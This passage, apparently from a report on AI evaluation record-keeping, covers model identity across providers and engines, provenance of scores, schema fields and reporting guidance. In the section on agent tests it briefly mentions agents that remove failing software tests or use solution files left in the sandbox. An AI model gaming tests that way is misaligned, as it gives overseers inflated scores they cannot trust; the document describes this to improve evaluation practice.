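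Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard in the summer of 2023 and ran it with its own staff. According to Latent Space, an AI newsletter, the leaderboard had covered more than 7,500 models and attracted over 2 million visitors by the time Hugging Face launched a second version in 2024. The new version had six harder benchmarks, because models had become too good at the old ones. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* now refers to the whole leaderboard in the past tense.

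Every Eval Ever seems to include the second version's scores. It has 27,444 results from Hugging Face, exactly six times 4,574, and at least 4,574 results for each of the six benchmarks. The total therefore can't include the first version's scores on 7,500 models. Those scores may well exist elsewhere, but a researcher who used only Every Eval Ever would miss most of the leaderboard's first year.

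Each of these collections was controlled by a single company, which could stop maintaining it when its priorities changed. The newer systems still have this problem. Every Eval Ever has contributors from dozens of institutions, but its store is on Hugging Face, as are the Community Evals scores and what remains of Papers with Code. A central store and a shared index are supposed to fail in different ways, but these two could both fail at once because they depend on the same host.

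The dependence is also growing. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes testing six open models on an engineering benchmark from Google. The whole test ran on Hugging Face's infrastructure, including the isolated environments in which the agents worked and the storage of their transcripts. This is convenient for researchers who don't have suitable machines, but it means the model, the test, the evidence and the ranking can all depend on one company.

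Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good that no organisation has enough incentive to build alone. Their governance rules cover roles, schema changes, disputes and credit for contributors, but not who would pay for the store or take it over if Hugging Face stopped hosting it.

The obvious protection is to copy the whole store to another host regularly, which is easy for a public store that anyone can download. Links are harder to protect. When a score on a model's page cites Every Eval Ever, the link is a full Hugging Face web address, which would stop working if the store moved. But the address ends with the record's unique identifier, so anyone with a copy of the store could still find the record. EvalHub's addresses begin with the registry's name and end with the hash, which stays the same when someone copies the package to another registry. A committee that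 includes the identifier or the hash in its approvals can therefore still find its evidence after changing hosts.

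## Identifying the system tested and the source of the score

A committee that finds a record by its hash still has to work out which system the record describes. The EvalEval Coalition gives the example of a model that appears as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. These names could refer to one system or to three. "gpt-4-0613" is a snapshot, a version that OpenAI froze in June 2023 and labelled with the date. "gpt-4" is an alias that OpenAI could point at a newer snapshot, so two people who tested "gpt-4" a few months apart may have tested different models. "OpenAI GPT-4" could mean either of these, or the ChatGPT app.

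*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels of identity. A checkpoint is one exact set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A variant is a named version, such as a dated release or one tuned to follow instructions. A family is a group of related variants. "gpt-4-0613" identifies a variant, and "OpenAI GPT-4" probably identifies only a family. A claim about a checkpoint needs evidence about the weights themselves, which a name can't provide.

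### What pins a system down

The weights are only one part of what a tester tests. To identify the whole system, a record needs at least:

- a hash or revision number for the weights, or the dated snapshot if the developer keeps the weights private;
- the provider that served the model and the date, or the name and version of the engine (the software that loads the weights and generates text) if the testers ran the model themselves;
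- the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's input;
- the scaffold and its version, with the tools that the agent could use;
- any safeguards, such as a filter that blocks some of the replies.

Other models' scores also depend heavily on the scaffold, as Claude Opus's do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by up to 11 points. The score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI, changed by up to 15 points. System prompts can vary even within one harness. OpenAI's simple-evals uses a one-line prompt for older GPT models, a long one for Claude 3 Opus and none for reasoning models.

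Safeguards are easy to forget because they are often separate products. The insurer with the broken scorer ran three systems on model A and passed their replies through a checking tool built on model B. A test of model A alone would provide little evidence about the replies customers receive.

### The same weights from different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough hardware can sell access to the model. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, began checking whether customers get the same model from each provider. It runs its own copy of the official weights with the developer's recommended settings, then gives the same three tests to this copy and to each provider's endpoint, the address where customers' software sends requests. The tests cover tool calling, hard academic questions and recall from long documents.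 An endpoint's overall result is the average of its three scores, each as a percentage of the copy's score on the same test.

Some endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the copy. Artificial Analysis attributes this to differences in how providers read and format the model's tool calls. An endpoint that scored 22% on tool calling but matched the copy on the other two tests would still get about 86% overall, so someone building an agent should look at the separate scores.

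A later comparison, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, lists 15 providers. Ten reach at least 97% of the copy's accuracy, and the other five include Google Vertex at 78% and Together AI at 81%. The problem also depends on the model, because most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the copy.

Providers often save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers. The evidence on GLM-5.2, another open model, suggests that quantisation doesn't explain every low score. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, a Japanese page comparing 17 offers of the model, shows DeepInfra at 73% and Nebius at 100%, although both use a 4-bit format. Limits on reply length also matter. Some providers cut GLM-5.2 off before it had finished reasoning, and the endpoints with the strictest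 limits scored at most half as much as the copy on the academic questions. The same page lists Baseten twice, with versions of GLM-5.2 that differ in speed and price, so even a company's name may not identify an endpoint.

When Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 through 15 providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy ranged from about 80% to below 40%, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, so part of the gap comes from overloaded servers. This is a fair way to compare services, since a customer gets no answer from a failed request, but it would be a poor measure of the model's own ability. Epoch AI doesn't normally score its published results this way.

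It also found that Amazon Bedrock, when reached through the intermediary OpenRouter, did not receive the setting for how hard gpt-oss-120b should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. A tester who recorded the setting as "high" would have misdescribed the system tested, even though "high" was the setting requested. Bedrock has the highest accuracy of all 15 providers in Artificial Analysis's later table, which is a good reason to record both the date of the test and the route used to reach the provider.

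Even when evaluators run a model on their own machines, its score can depend on the software used to run it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models through five engines and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, settings and type of chip the same. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, solved 78.47% of the maths problems in GSM8K with the reference program and 61.87% with Ollama, a gap of 16.6 points. Without Ollama, the model's scores ranged from 73.54% to 78.47%, so most of the gap is specific to that engine. The scores of a larger model, Qwen3 30B, varied by only 0.09 points on the same test across all the engines.

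Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to default settings, which a tester can correct, and partly to tiny rounding differences caused by the techniques that make engines fast. A rounding difference can change one token early in an answer, and everything after it may then change. Switching from the reference program to an engine called LMDeploy reversed the order of two models on GPQA Diamond, though the new leader was ahead by only one question. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines in January 2026, so a note that someone ran a model "locally" does little to identify the engine.

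Naming the engine may not be enough to reproduce a transcript. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that keeping the same engine and changing only the code that computes attention (how strongly each token bears on the others) altered the generated text on 39 to 55% of prompts. Scores probably changed much less, because different wording often leads to the same final answer.

All of this assumes that the provider is serving the model it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the tested endpoints for Llama, Meta's family of open models, deviated from the reference weights. A provider might quantise a model, replace it with a smaller one or go back to an older version. The paper proposes an inexpensive check based on the fact that models are bad at random choices. When asked for a random number, each model gives some numbers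 more often than others, in its own pattern. A tester can request a one-token answer many times and compare the frequency of each answer with the pattern for a known model. This needs only the text of the replies, which any endpoint provides. Testers could run the check on the day of the evaluation and keep the result with the record.

The entry for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* is a good example of a full description. It gives the revision of the weights, the engine and its version, a hash of the software package that contained the engine, the number formats, the type and number of chips, and the launch settings. The entry for gpt-oss-120b gives neither the weights revision nor the package hash, so someone repeating that test has to trust that the files under the model's and package's names are still the same.

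### Duplicate records

Suppose a repository has three records that give "gpt-4" a score of 86 on the same benchmark. One comes from a run in March, another is a copy of that result from a leaderboard, and the third comes from a new run in June. If a program merges all three because they match, it loses the June run, which is evidence that the result can be reproduced. If it keeps all three, it counts the March run twice.

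Every Eval Ever keeps all three. Each run gets a random identifier, and the analyst decides later which records belong together. Batzner and colleagues chose this because they doubted that any fixed list of settings could identify a run uniquely, and many records lack the settings anyway. Nothing gets lost, but every analyst has to do the matching again, and two analysts may do it differently. For example, an analyst who doesn't notice that the store spells Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two ways will see two moderately popular models instead of one very popular one. Batzner and colleagues plan to supply code for the most common matching rules.

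Evaluation Cards, the coalition's website, matches names centrally. Its software looks up each name in a table of known aliases. If that fails, it ignores capitals and punctuation, so "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" match. Next it removes any ending that appears on a short list. If it still finds no match, it leaves the name unchanged and flags it for human review. The site keeps the original name beside the standard one. For example, it files a GPT-4o result from November 2024 under GPT-4o, with the snapshot date in a separate field.

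The riskiest step is removing endings from model names, because some endings mark quantised versions, which the software then treats as the original model. GLM-5.2 did fine in a 4-bit format at one provider, but a repository should not assume that quantised models always do.

The coalition checked a random sample of 200 names of each kind and found that the software had matched 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names correctly. The coalition had tuned the matching rules on the same collection, so accuracy on new data is probably lower. When two sources use different names for the same benchmark, the software has to match both correctly, which would happen about 60% of the time (0.774 × 0.774) if its errors were independent.

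A wrong match can look like a disagreement between testers. The coalition gives the example of Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9%, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the example doesn't give the size, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

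### The path to GPT-5's score on "MATH"

Benchmarks have the same naming problem as models. Evaluation Cards deals with it by giving each score a five-level path. The coalition's example is a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH", a benchmark of competition maths problems.

| Level | What it identifies | GPT-5's 0.994 |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
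| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the test | advanced-math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

GPT-5 scored 99.4% on one part of MATH-500, a 500-question selection from MATH, in a collection published by Artificial Analysis. Anyone who compared this with another model's score on all of MATH would be comparing results on different questions. Evaluation Cards also has MATH-500 scores for GPT-5 from three organisations, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. A reader who saw only the label "MATH" would probably take the 99.4% for a fourth, higher score on the same test.

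Composite scores can also lead people to count results twice. A record from HELM's Capabilities suite gives GPT-4o's scores on five benchmarks and their mean, 0.634. Evaluation Cards separates these into six results and marks the mean as a summary, which keeps it out of averages across the whole collection.

Scores can differ at the metric level because programs calculate the same metric in different ways. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Programs calculate it by adding up the model's prediction errors over the whole text, dividing by a count and raising e to the power of the result. Some divide by the number of tokens and others by the number of words. Batzner and colleagues show that for Llama-2-7B on the same text, this changes the perplexity from 5.47 to 8.79. Researchers use perplexity to judge how much compression has damaged a model. If they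 took the original model's score from one program and the compressed model's score from the other, they could blame compression for a difference caused entirely by the choice of count.

A path can be unclear if its source uses unclear labels. The coalition lists three subject splits for MATH (algebra, number theory and geometry), and "advanced-math" is not one of them, so a reader would have to ask Artificial Analysis which questions that label covers. The path also describes only the test. GPT-5 can reason for a longer or shorter time, and the reader has to look elsewhere in the record for the setting that produced the score of 0.994.

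Versions of a benchmark can also be confused. The matching software can separate them if the source put the version in the name, but many sources don't. Artificial Analysis recently corrected the answer key for two questions in its long-document test and kept the test's name, AA-LCR-25. If both questions are among the 25 in its provider comparison, the correction alone could move a score by up to eight points. Artificial Analysis gives the new version number in its methodology, but anyone who copies only the score and the test's name will lose it.

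### Following a figure back to its run

Once readers know which system and test a score belongs to, they need to know where the score came from. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general model of provenance called PROV. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a number. An activity is something that happens over time, such as an evaluation run. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. PROV connects these with a small set of relations, including "was generated by" and "was derived from".

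Suppose a hospital's purchasing report gives Kimi K2 Thinking a score of 84.3% on GPQA Diamond. The figure matches a real record that the EvalEval Coalition prints as an example, from a software company called Writer. In PROV's terms, the chain from the report back to the test would be:

- The figure in the hospital's report (an entity) *was derived from* the score in Writer's record, 0.8434, or 167 correct answers out of 198.
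- That score *was generated by* a run (an activity) on 18 April 2026.
- The run *used* three entities: Kimi K2 Thinking, served with an engine called SGLang; version 0.3.0 of Writer's own harness, wasp; and a copy of the questions from a Hugging Face account called reasoningMIA.
- The run *was associated with* Writer (an agent), which the record lists as a third party.
- The copy of the questions *was derived from* the original GPQA Diamond.

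Writer's record supports every link from the score to the run and its inputs except the last. It names the copy of the questions but doesn't connect it to the original, which is in a different Hugging Face account. Evaluation Cards matches the two by name. The copy probably matches the original, but comparing hashes of the questions would show whether it does, just as hashes exposed the mismatch in HELM's Entity-Matching benchmark. PROV provides a standard way to state such links but doesn't check them, so a well-formed record can still be false.

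Many chains are much shorter. Every Eval Ever has a field that records whether a result came from an evaluation run or was copied from a document, such as a paper or a leaderboard. The HELM record for GPT-4o was copied. It leads only to a published table, and its harness version is marked "unknown". Researchers at Stanford certainly ran the test, but nobody can trace this record to their run. Since most of the store's results come from alphaXiv, most chains there probably end at a document too.

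Copying also creates false agreement. Suppose a developer announces a score of 90, and two websites add it to their tables. A repository that collects from all three then has matching records from three organisations, which makes the score look unusually well confirmed even though only one run took place. If each copy had a "was derived from" link, an analyst could trace the copies to the announcement and count the score once.

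### Who ran the test

A result is first-party if the system's developer produced it and third-party if someone independent did. The distinction matters because developers choose which results to publish and benefit from high ones. On Evaluation Cards, 27 of GPT-5's 213 results (13%) are first-party. For some tests, including FrontierMath (a set of very hard maths problems), the developer's result is the only one.

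Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found that most agreed closely, so a developer's score isn't necessarily inflated. The analysis covered one benchmark and each developer's best model, so the finding may not extend to tests that leave more choice in how they are run, such as agent tests. One exception was a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes the settings differed, but couldn't say which ones because testers often don't publish them.

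The repositories do not determine for themselves whether an evaluator is independent. In Every Eval Ever, whoever contributes the record fills in the evaluator's relationship to the developer. Batzner and colleagues list the options as "first-party", "third-party" and "self", where "self" means the record's contributors. These are not entirely clear, because a company uploading scores for its own model could truthfully choose either "first-party" or "self". Evaluation Cards has "collaborative" in place of "self", for tests a developer and an outsider carry out together.

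A single label for who ran a test can't describe every interest involved. When Epoch AI compared providers, OpenRouter paid for the tests that went through its platform. Epoch AI disclosed this and says it kept full editorial control. It would still count as a third party in any of these schemes, so a reader who saw only the label would not learn about the sponsorship. A free-text field for funding and access would fix this with little extra work.

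The EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* describes a verified mark for results that an organisation submits through its own Hugging Face account. The mark makes it harder to submit results in someone else's name, but it does not prove that the organisation ran the test.

### How often anyone checks a score

Evaluation Cards also gives a rough idea of how much independent checking happens in public. In June 2026 it had results for 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and 98.2% of them had results from only one party. Of the remaining pairs, about 900 in total, 180 had both a first-party and a third-party result.

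The developer is the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure may be misleadingly low, because developers may publish many of their own safety results in reports that nobody has added to the collection.

To see whether different parties agree, the coalition groups results that share a model, a benchmark and a metric. It flags a group if the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which for accuracy means more than five percentage points. Of the 181 groups with scores from more than one organisation, 94 (51.9%) exceeded the threshold.

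The 181 groups are about 0.4% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the collection, and they are not a random sample, so they do not show that half of all published scores are unreliable. Several organisations tend to test the same model only when it is popular, and they may do so partly because they doubt an earlier score. The rate of disagreement in the rest of the collection could be higher or lower, and nobody can tell which without a second result to compare.

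The coalition also reports that scores diverged in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one party, or about 65 pairs. It presents the two rates as equivalent, but they have different denominators. About 900 pairs have more than one party and there are only 181 groups, so the parties in most of these pairs probably never reported the same metric. The coalition seems to have counted those pairs as if the parties had agreed when it calculated the 7.2%.

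Some of the 94 disagreements may also be due to chance, since the threshold does not account for random variation. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss could score from about 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond with no change in set-up, a range wider than the five-point threshold. Because the rule compares the highest score with the lowest, a group with eight reporters is also more likely to exceed the threshold than a group with two, even if all the reporters are equally careful.

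Errors in matching names affect both main findings. If the software merges two different benchmarks, their scores may appear to disagree when they don't. If it splits one benchmark into two, a pair that two organisations tested will look like two pairs with one tester each, so the true share of pairs with a single reporter may be somewhat below 98.2%.

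## Recording the conditions under which a score was obtained

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and still get different scores, because they may present the questions or mark the answers differently. LLaMA 65B, for example, has received MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8.

### Two ways to mark a multiple-choice answer

HELM, the harness that produced the score of 63.7, had the model write one token after each question and marked the answer right if that token was the correct letter. The version of lm-eval-harness that produced the 48.8 instead calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, counting the letter and the full wording together, and took the most probable one as the model's answer.

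These rules can give different results on the same question. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives the letter B a probability of 60% and the letter C 30%. HELM marks the model right. Suppose also that B's wording is long and unusual, so the model gives it a probability of 1% after seeing the letter, while C's short wording gets 5%. The whole of answer B then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, and the whole of C has 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so lm-eval-harness takes C as the model's answer and marks it wrong.

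The gap over the whole benchmark was 14.9 points, or about one question in seven. Batzner and colleagues treat both scores as valid, though someone who plans to use the model's written answers would probably find HELM's more relevant. Every Eval Ever keeps both records, with the harness named in each. The schema also includes a field for the harness's version, since developers sometimes change how a harness marks answers.

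### Perplexity per token and per word

With Llama-2-7B's two perplexities, 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, it's possible to work out where the difference comes from. If L is the total loss, or summed prediction error, the two programs use these formulas:

- perplexity per token = e^(L ÷ number of tokens)
- perplexity per word = e^(L ÷ number of words)

Taking natural logarithms gives L ÷ tokens = 1.699 and L ÷ words = 2.174. Dividing the second by the first cancels L and leaves the number of tokens per word, 2.174 ÷ 1.699, or about 1.28.

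The ratio varies between models because they split text into tokens differently. OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies only 1.05 tokens per word. Llama's perplexity is 50% lower than OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word. The per-token figures make Llama's lead look bigger because it splits the text into more pieces, each of which is easier to predict on average.

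OPT's ratio is suspiciously low, because English text usually has about 1.3 tokens per word. Batzner and colleagues state that L is identical in both programs, but the programs may also have differed in another way, such as in how much earlier text the model could see when it made each prediction. Counting the tokens directly would show whether they did. lm-eval-harness can also report perplexity per byte, so a score labelled "perplexity" could come from at least three different calculations.

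### The schema, block by block

Every Eval Ever drew on structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110 more. It gave an item its own field if at least one existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and other people were expected to be able to supply it. Anything else went into a free-form field for additional details or was left out.

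Every record must have a schema version, a run identifier and a creation date. It must also have blocks describing the source, the harness, the model and the results.

The source block records who supplied the result, whether it came from a run or a document, and how the evaluator is related to the model's developer. This helps an analyst avoid counting a copied score as a second measurement. The block doesn't record the evaluator's relationship to the benchmark's creators, who may also have an interest in the outcome. A contributor raised this gap in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a 2026 collection of comments on the schema.

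The harness block requires a name and a version, but a contributor who doesn't know them can enter "unknown" for both, and the record will still pass validation.

The model block must include the model's identifier, but naming the provider or engine that ran the model is optional. Omitting the provider or engine can hide the differences between providers that Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI measured.

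Recording generation settings, such as temperature, maximum reply length, the prompt template and whether the model reasoned before answering, is optional. The length limit matters because a model that runs out of tokens before it answers will usually get no credit for a question it might have got right. The number of worked examples in the prompt can also change a score, but the converter for lm-eval-harness records it under additional details, so someone who searches only the standard fields won't find it.

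Each entry in the results block needs the name of the test, the source of its questions, a description of the metric and the score. The metric's description can include its range, so that nobody mistakes 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 0.82%. It can also name the model that graded the answers and give that model's instructions. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a score rose because the answers improved or because the grading became more lenient.

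The link to an item-level file is optional. Such a file can help explain a surprising average, but it can also contain errors. If an lm-eval-harness log has no numeric score for an item, the converter enters zero and marks the answer incorrect. The missing score then looks the same as a wrong answer, much like the zeros from Pythia's empty replies.

### One complete record

Suppose an insurer tests a model from a developer called ExampleLab on 500 questions about the insurer's claims rules. A complete record in this schema might contain the following, with the field names in plain English.

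| Field | Value | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Schema version | 0.2.2 | Yes |
| Run identifier | claims-qa/examplelab/model-b/1793610000 | Yes |
| Record created | 2 November 2026, 09:00 UTC | Yes |
| Test run | 30 October 2026 | No |
| Source | The insurer's own run; third party | Yes |
| Harness | Inspect AI, 0.3.150 | Yes |
| Model | examplelab/model-b | Yes |
| Provider | ExampleLab's own service | No |
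| Test and questions | Claims-QA 2.1, private dataset | Yes |
| Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better | Yes |
| Score | 0.82 (410 of 500) | Yes |
| Standard error | 0.017 | No |
| Generation settings | Temperature 0; at most 1,024 tokens per reply; prompt template 3; reasoning off | No |
| Item-level file | 500 rows, with location and hash | No |

The long number at the end of the identifier is the date of creation, counted in seconds since the start of 1970.

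In December a colleague repeats the test and gets 0.71, which is 55 fewer correct answers. The two records match except for the length limit, which is now 256 tokens. The new item-level file shows that 58 replies stopped mid-sentence, enough to explain the whole drop. If the insurer had filled in only the required fields, both records would still be valid, and the colleague might reasonably conclude that ExampleLab had made the model worse.

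Even the same settings don't guarantee the same answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) notes that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

### Settings that testers tried and discarded

The record of a final run doesn't show how the testers chose its settings. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts. Each would score 70% on average, but chance typically moves a single run up or down by 3 points. The best of the 20 runs will score about 75.6% on average, so if the team reports only that run, more than five points of the score will be due to luck.

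The International Network advises testers to choose prompts and settings on one group of questions and report the score on another. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. They should tag each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test, so that nobody later cites a debugging run as a result.

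This removes the bias from choosing the best run but leaves fewer questions for the final score. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the final group would have about 40 to 60. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 points, larger than the bias in the example. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the groups usually matters more. For a benchmark this small, a team might do better to tune its prompts on a different set of science questions and keep all 198 for the final score.

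The Network also suggests using the exploratory questions to check that a provider isn't serving a degraded model. Testers would compare their results with published scores and investigate any large difference. But five questions can reveal only a badly broken set-up. A model whose accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60% would still get at least four of the five right about a third of the time.

### What agent tests add

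The International Network excludes agent tests from its guide because they raise further questions about scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run code without affecting other systems. Every Eval Ever can record many of the extra conditions. Its converter for Inspect logs copies the tools available to the agent, the steps of the test plan, the limits on the run, the sandbox configuration and the rules for retrying failed requests.

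A record should state whether the sandbox had internet access, because an agent with access may look up the answers. The Network also warns of agents that remove failing software tests or find solution files left in the environment. A high score under those conditions could reflect a flaw in the sandbox.

Scaffolds affect cost as well as accuracy. Batzner and colleagues looked at results from CocoaBench, a test of general digital agents, for two scaffolds that both used GPT-5.4. Codex and OpenClaw reached the same accuracy, but Codex cost less and was faster on average. A buyer would not see these differences if the record included only accuracy.

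On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code cost less than CORE-Agent with both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1, but CORE-Agent scored higher with Opus 4.1. A buyer of that model would have to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth the higher cost.

Hardware belongs in the record because it can determine whether an agent finishes a task. If an agent has 30 minutes to compile a large program, and compiling takes 25 minutes on one machine and 40 on another, the same agent can pass on the first and fail on the second, although both records give the same time limit. Memory can have a similar effect, because the operating system may kill a program that uses too much. If this happened on five tasks that the agent would otherwise have solved in a 100-task test, its score would fall by five points. The EvalEval Coalition does not include hardware in the minimum it looks for in a reproducible record, so two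 records could meet that minimum without showing that the hardware differed.

Repeating each task reduces random error and also shows how consistently an agent succeeds. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of attempts. One always solves the same seven tasks in ten, and the other has a 70% chance on every task. If each task is attempted five times, the first agent will succeed all five times on 70% of the tasks, and the second on only about 17% (0.7⁵). A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but it couldn't do this with the second, which may fail on any task.

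Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to proposed guidance from the US standards agency, argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. Five runs cost five times as much as one, which is a serious objection for expensive agent tests. Testers who can afford only one run should at least record that they did only one.

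### How often the fields are filled

The EvalEval Coalition checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric on Evaluation Cards for a minimal set of fields. Ordinary tests needed the temperature and the maximum reply length. Agent tests also needed the harness, the test plan and the run limits. At least one of these fields was missing from 48,698 combinations (96.5%). The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result included a test plan or run limits.

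Temperature is therefore recorded in about 6% of these results, well below the 23% for Every Eval Ever. Most of the difference probably arises because the 23% weights each format equally, so a small leaderboard that always records the temperature counts as much as a format with 100,000 results that never does. The 6% weights every result equally, which makes it the better guide to what a randomly chosen record will contain, while the 23% better reflects the reporting habits of the different sources.

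Every Eval Ever has other gaps that are as large. On the same average across formats, 30% of rows include the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate, and only 3% include the model's size. Basic identifying information is much more complete, with a model name in every row and a link to the source in 96%.

These figures measure what reached the collections, which may be less than what testers published. A paper might give the temperature in an appendix, for example, but nobody copied it into the record. A blank can also be correct, because some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature. The EvalEval Coalition argues that the patterns would persist on any platform that used the same sources, but someone who read those sources more carefully would probably find some of the missing settings.

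The coalition also compared developers with independent testers on 180 model-benchmark pairs for which it had results from both. Developers' results had 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields filled, compared with 16.6% for independent results. One likely reason is that developers often publish scores in announcements, whereas independent testers are more likely to supply harness logs, which include the settings automatically. Without those settings, an outsider whose score differs from the developer's often can't find out why, as Epoch AI discovered with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

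The benchmarks themselves are also thinly documented. The coalition checked each one for 28 fields, including what the benchmark measures, its intended uses and its known limitations. The median benchmark had three of them filled in. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry from Auto-BenchmarkCards, the automatic system that supplies most of this information. The median benchmark is therefore probably one that the system hadn't covered yet, and its creators may have documented it well elsewhere. Two fields were empty for every benchmark. One of them, whether the benchmark is still in active use, depends entirely on voluntary disclosure.

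### Guidance on what to report

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on these questions, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). The EvalEval Coalition's reference list mistakenly gives it the title of a different document, on misuse risk. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. A final version doesn't seem to exist yet. NIST's news list showed none in early December 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list doesn't clearly show the January draft either. The International Network's guide, published in July, also links to the draft.

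The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University, it asks testers to document their settings, share details of the evaluation, qualify their claims, and consider publishing item-level results as well as averages. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers would add a warning that a single run can't show that an agent is reliable.

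The International Network builds on the draft with a more specific list of what independent testers should keep, including the model version, provider, prompt templates, marking rules and exact revision of the test code. Testers should also document whether the model's safeguards were on and describe any attempts to bypass them. If a model graded the answers, they should keep its logs as well as the tested model's.

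Evaluation Cards draws on 730 recommendations on evaluation practice, extracted from 52 papers, but includes fields only for information that testers were likely to publish. It leaves details such as pilot runs to other mechanisms, including preregistration, in which testers publish their plan before they start. This makes the cards easier to fill in, but someone reading only the card can't tell whether the published score was the best of 20 attempts.

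STREAM and Eval Factsheets, both from 2025, are templates for people to fill in. STREAM is for developers' reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and Eval Factsheets is a general questionnaire about how an evaluation works. The coalition classes both as partial reporting frameworks and says neither has a schema for data from individual runs. They could help a developer write a clearer report, but someone would still have to copy the results into a repository. The NIST draft has the same limitation, since a developer could follow all its advice and still publish the results in a PDF that software can't easily search.

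### Whether to accept partial records

A repository that required every result to include all of the coalition's minimal fields would have kept 1,763 of the 50,461 combinations. If the 180 pairs are typical, it would have lost nearly all the results that developers reported about their own models. Researchers could no longer use it to compare developers' scores with independent ones, and that comparison is one of the main uses of a public collection.

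Batzner and colleagues accept partial records for this reason. The EvalEval Coalition does the same and shows readers what is missing without giving a grade or pass mark. It argues that long forms duplicate work and that people have not adopted them in the past.

Some contributors to Every Eval Ever want stricter rules. In July 2026, the schema review had 79 open comments and no resolved ones. One proposal would require contributors to state whether they ran the model locally or through a remote service, and to link to the weights if these are public. The best argument for such requirements is that people who could supply the details may not bother unless they have to, and settings that are easy to save during a run can be impossible to recover after the tester has moved on or the provider has changed the model.

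A stricter schema needs a way to represent missing information. The reviewers haven't settled whether contributors should be able to enter "unknown" in every field, including numeric ones. Recording an unknown temperature as zero would be misleading, because zero is a common setting. Separate values for "unknown", "not applicable" and "withheld" would avoid this confusion and show which gaps someone might be able to fill.

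An organisation can be stricter with its own tests than a public collection can be with other people's. It can reject new runs that lack complete settings, because the harness has usually logged most of them and the tester can still supply the rest. It can accept older results with their gaps marked.

It can also set a higher standard for relying on a result than for storing it. The insurer's committee might approve a system only from complete records, which would give teams a reason to fill in the fields. The same rule would be dangerous for bad results, because a team could dismiss a worrying score by pointing to a missing temperature setting. If the record of a failure is incomplete, the committee should ask for another run.

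## Keeping item-level results and transcripts

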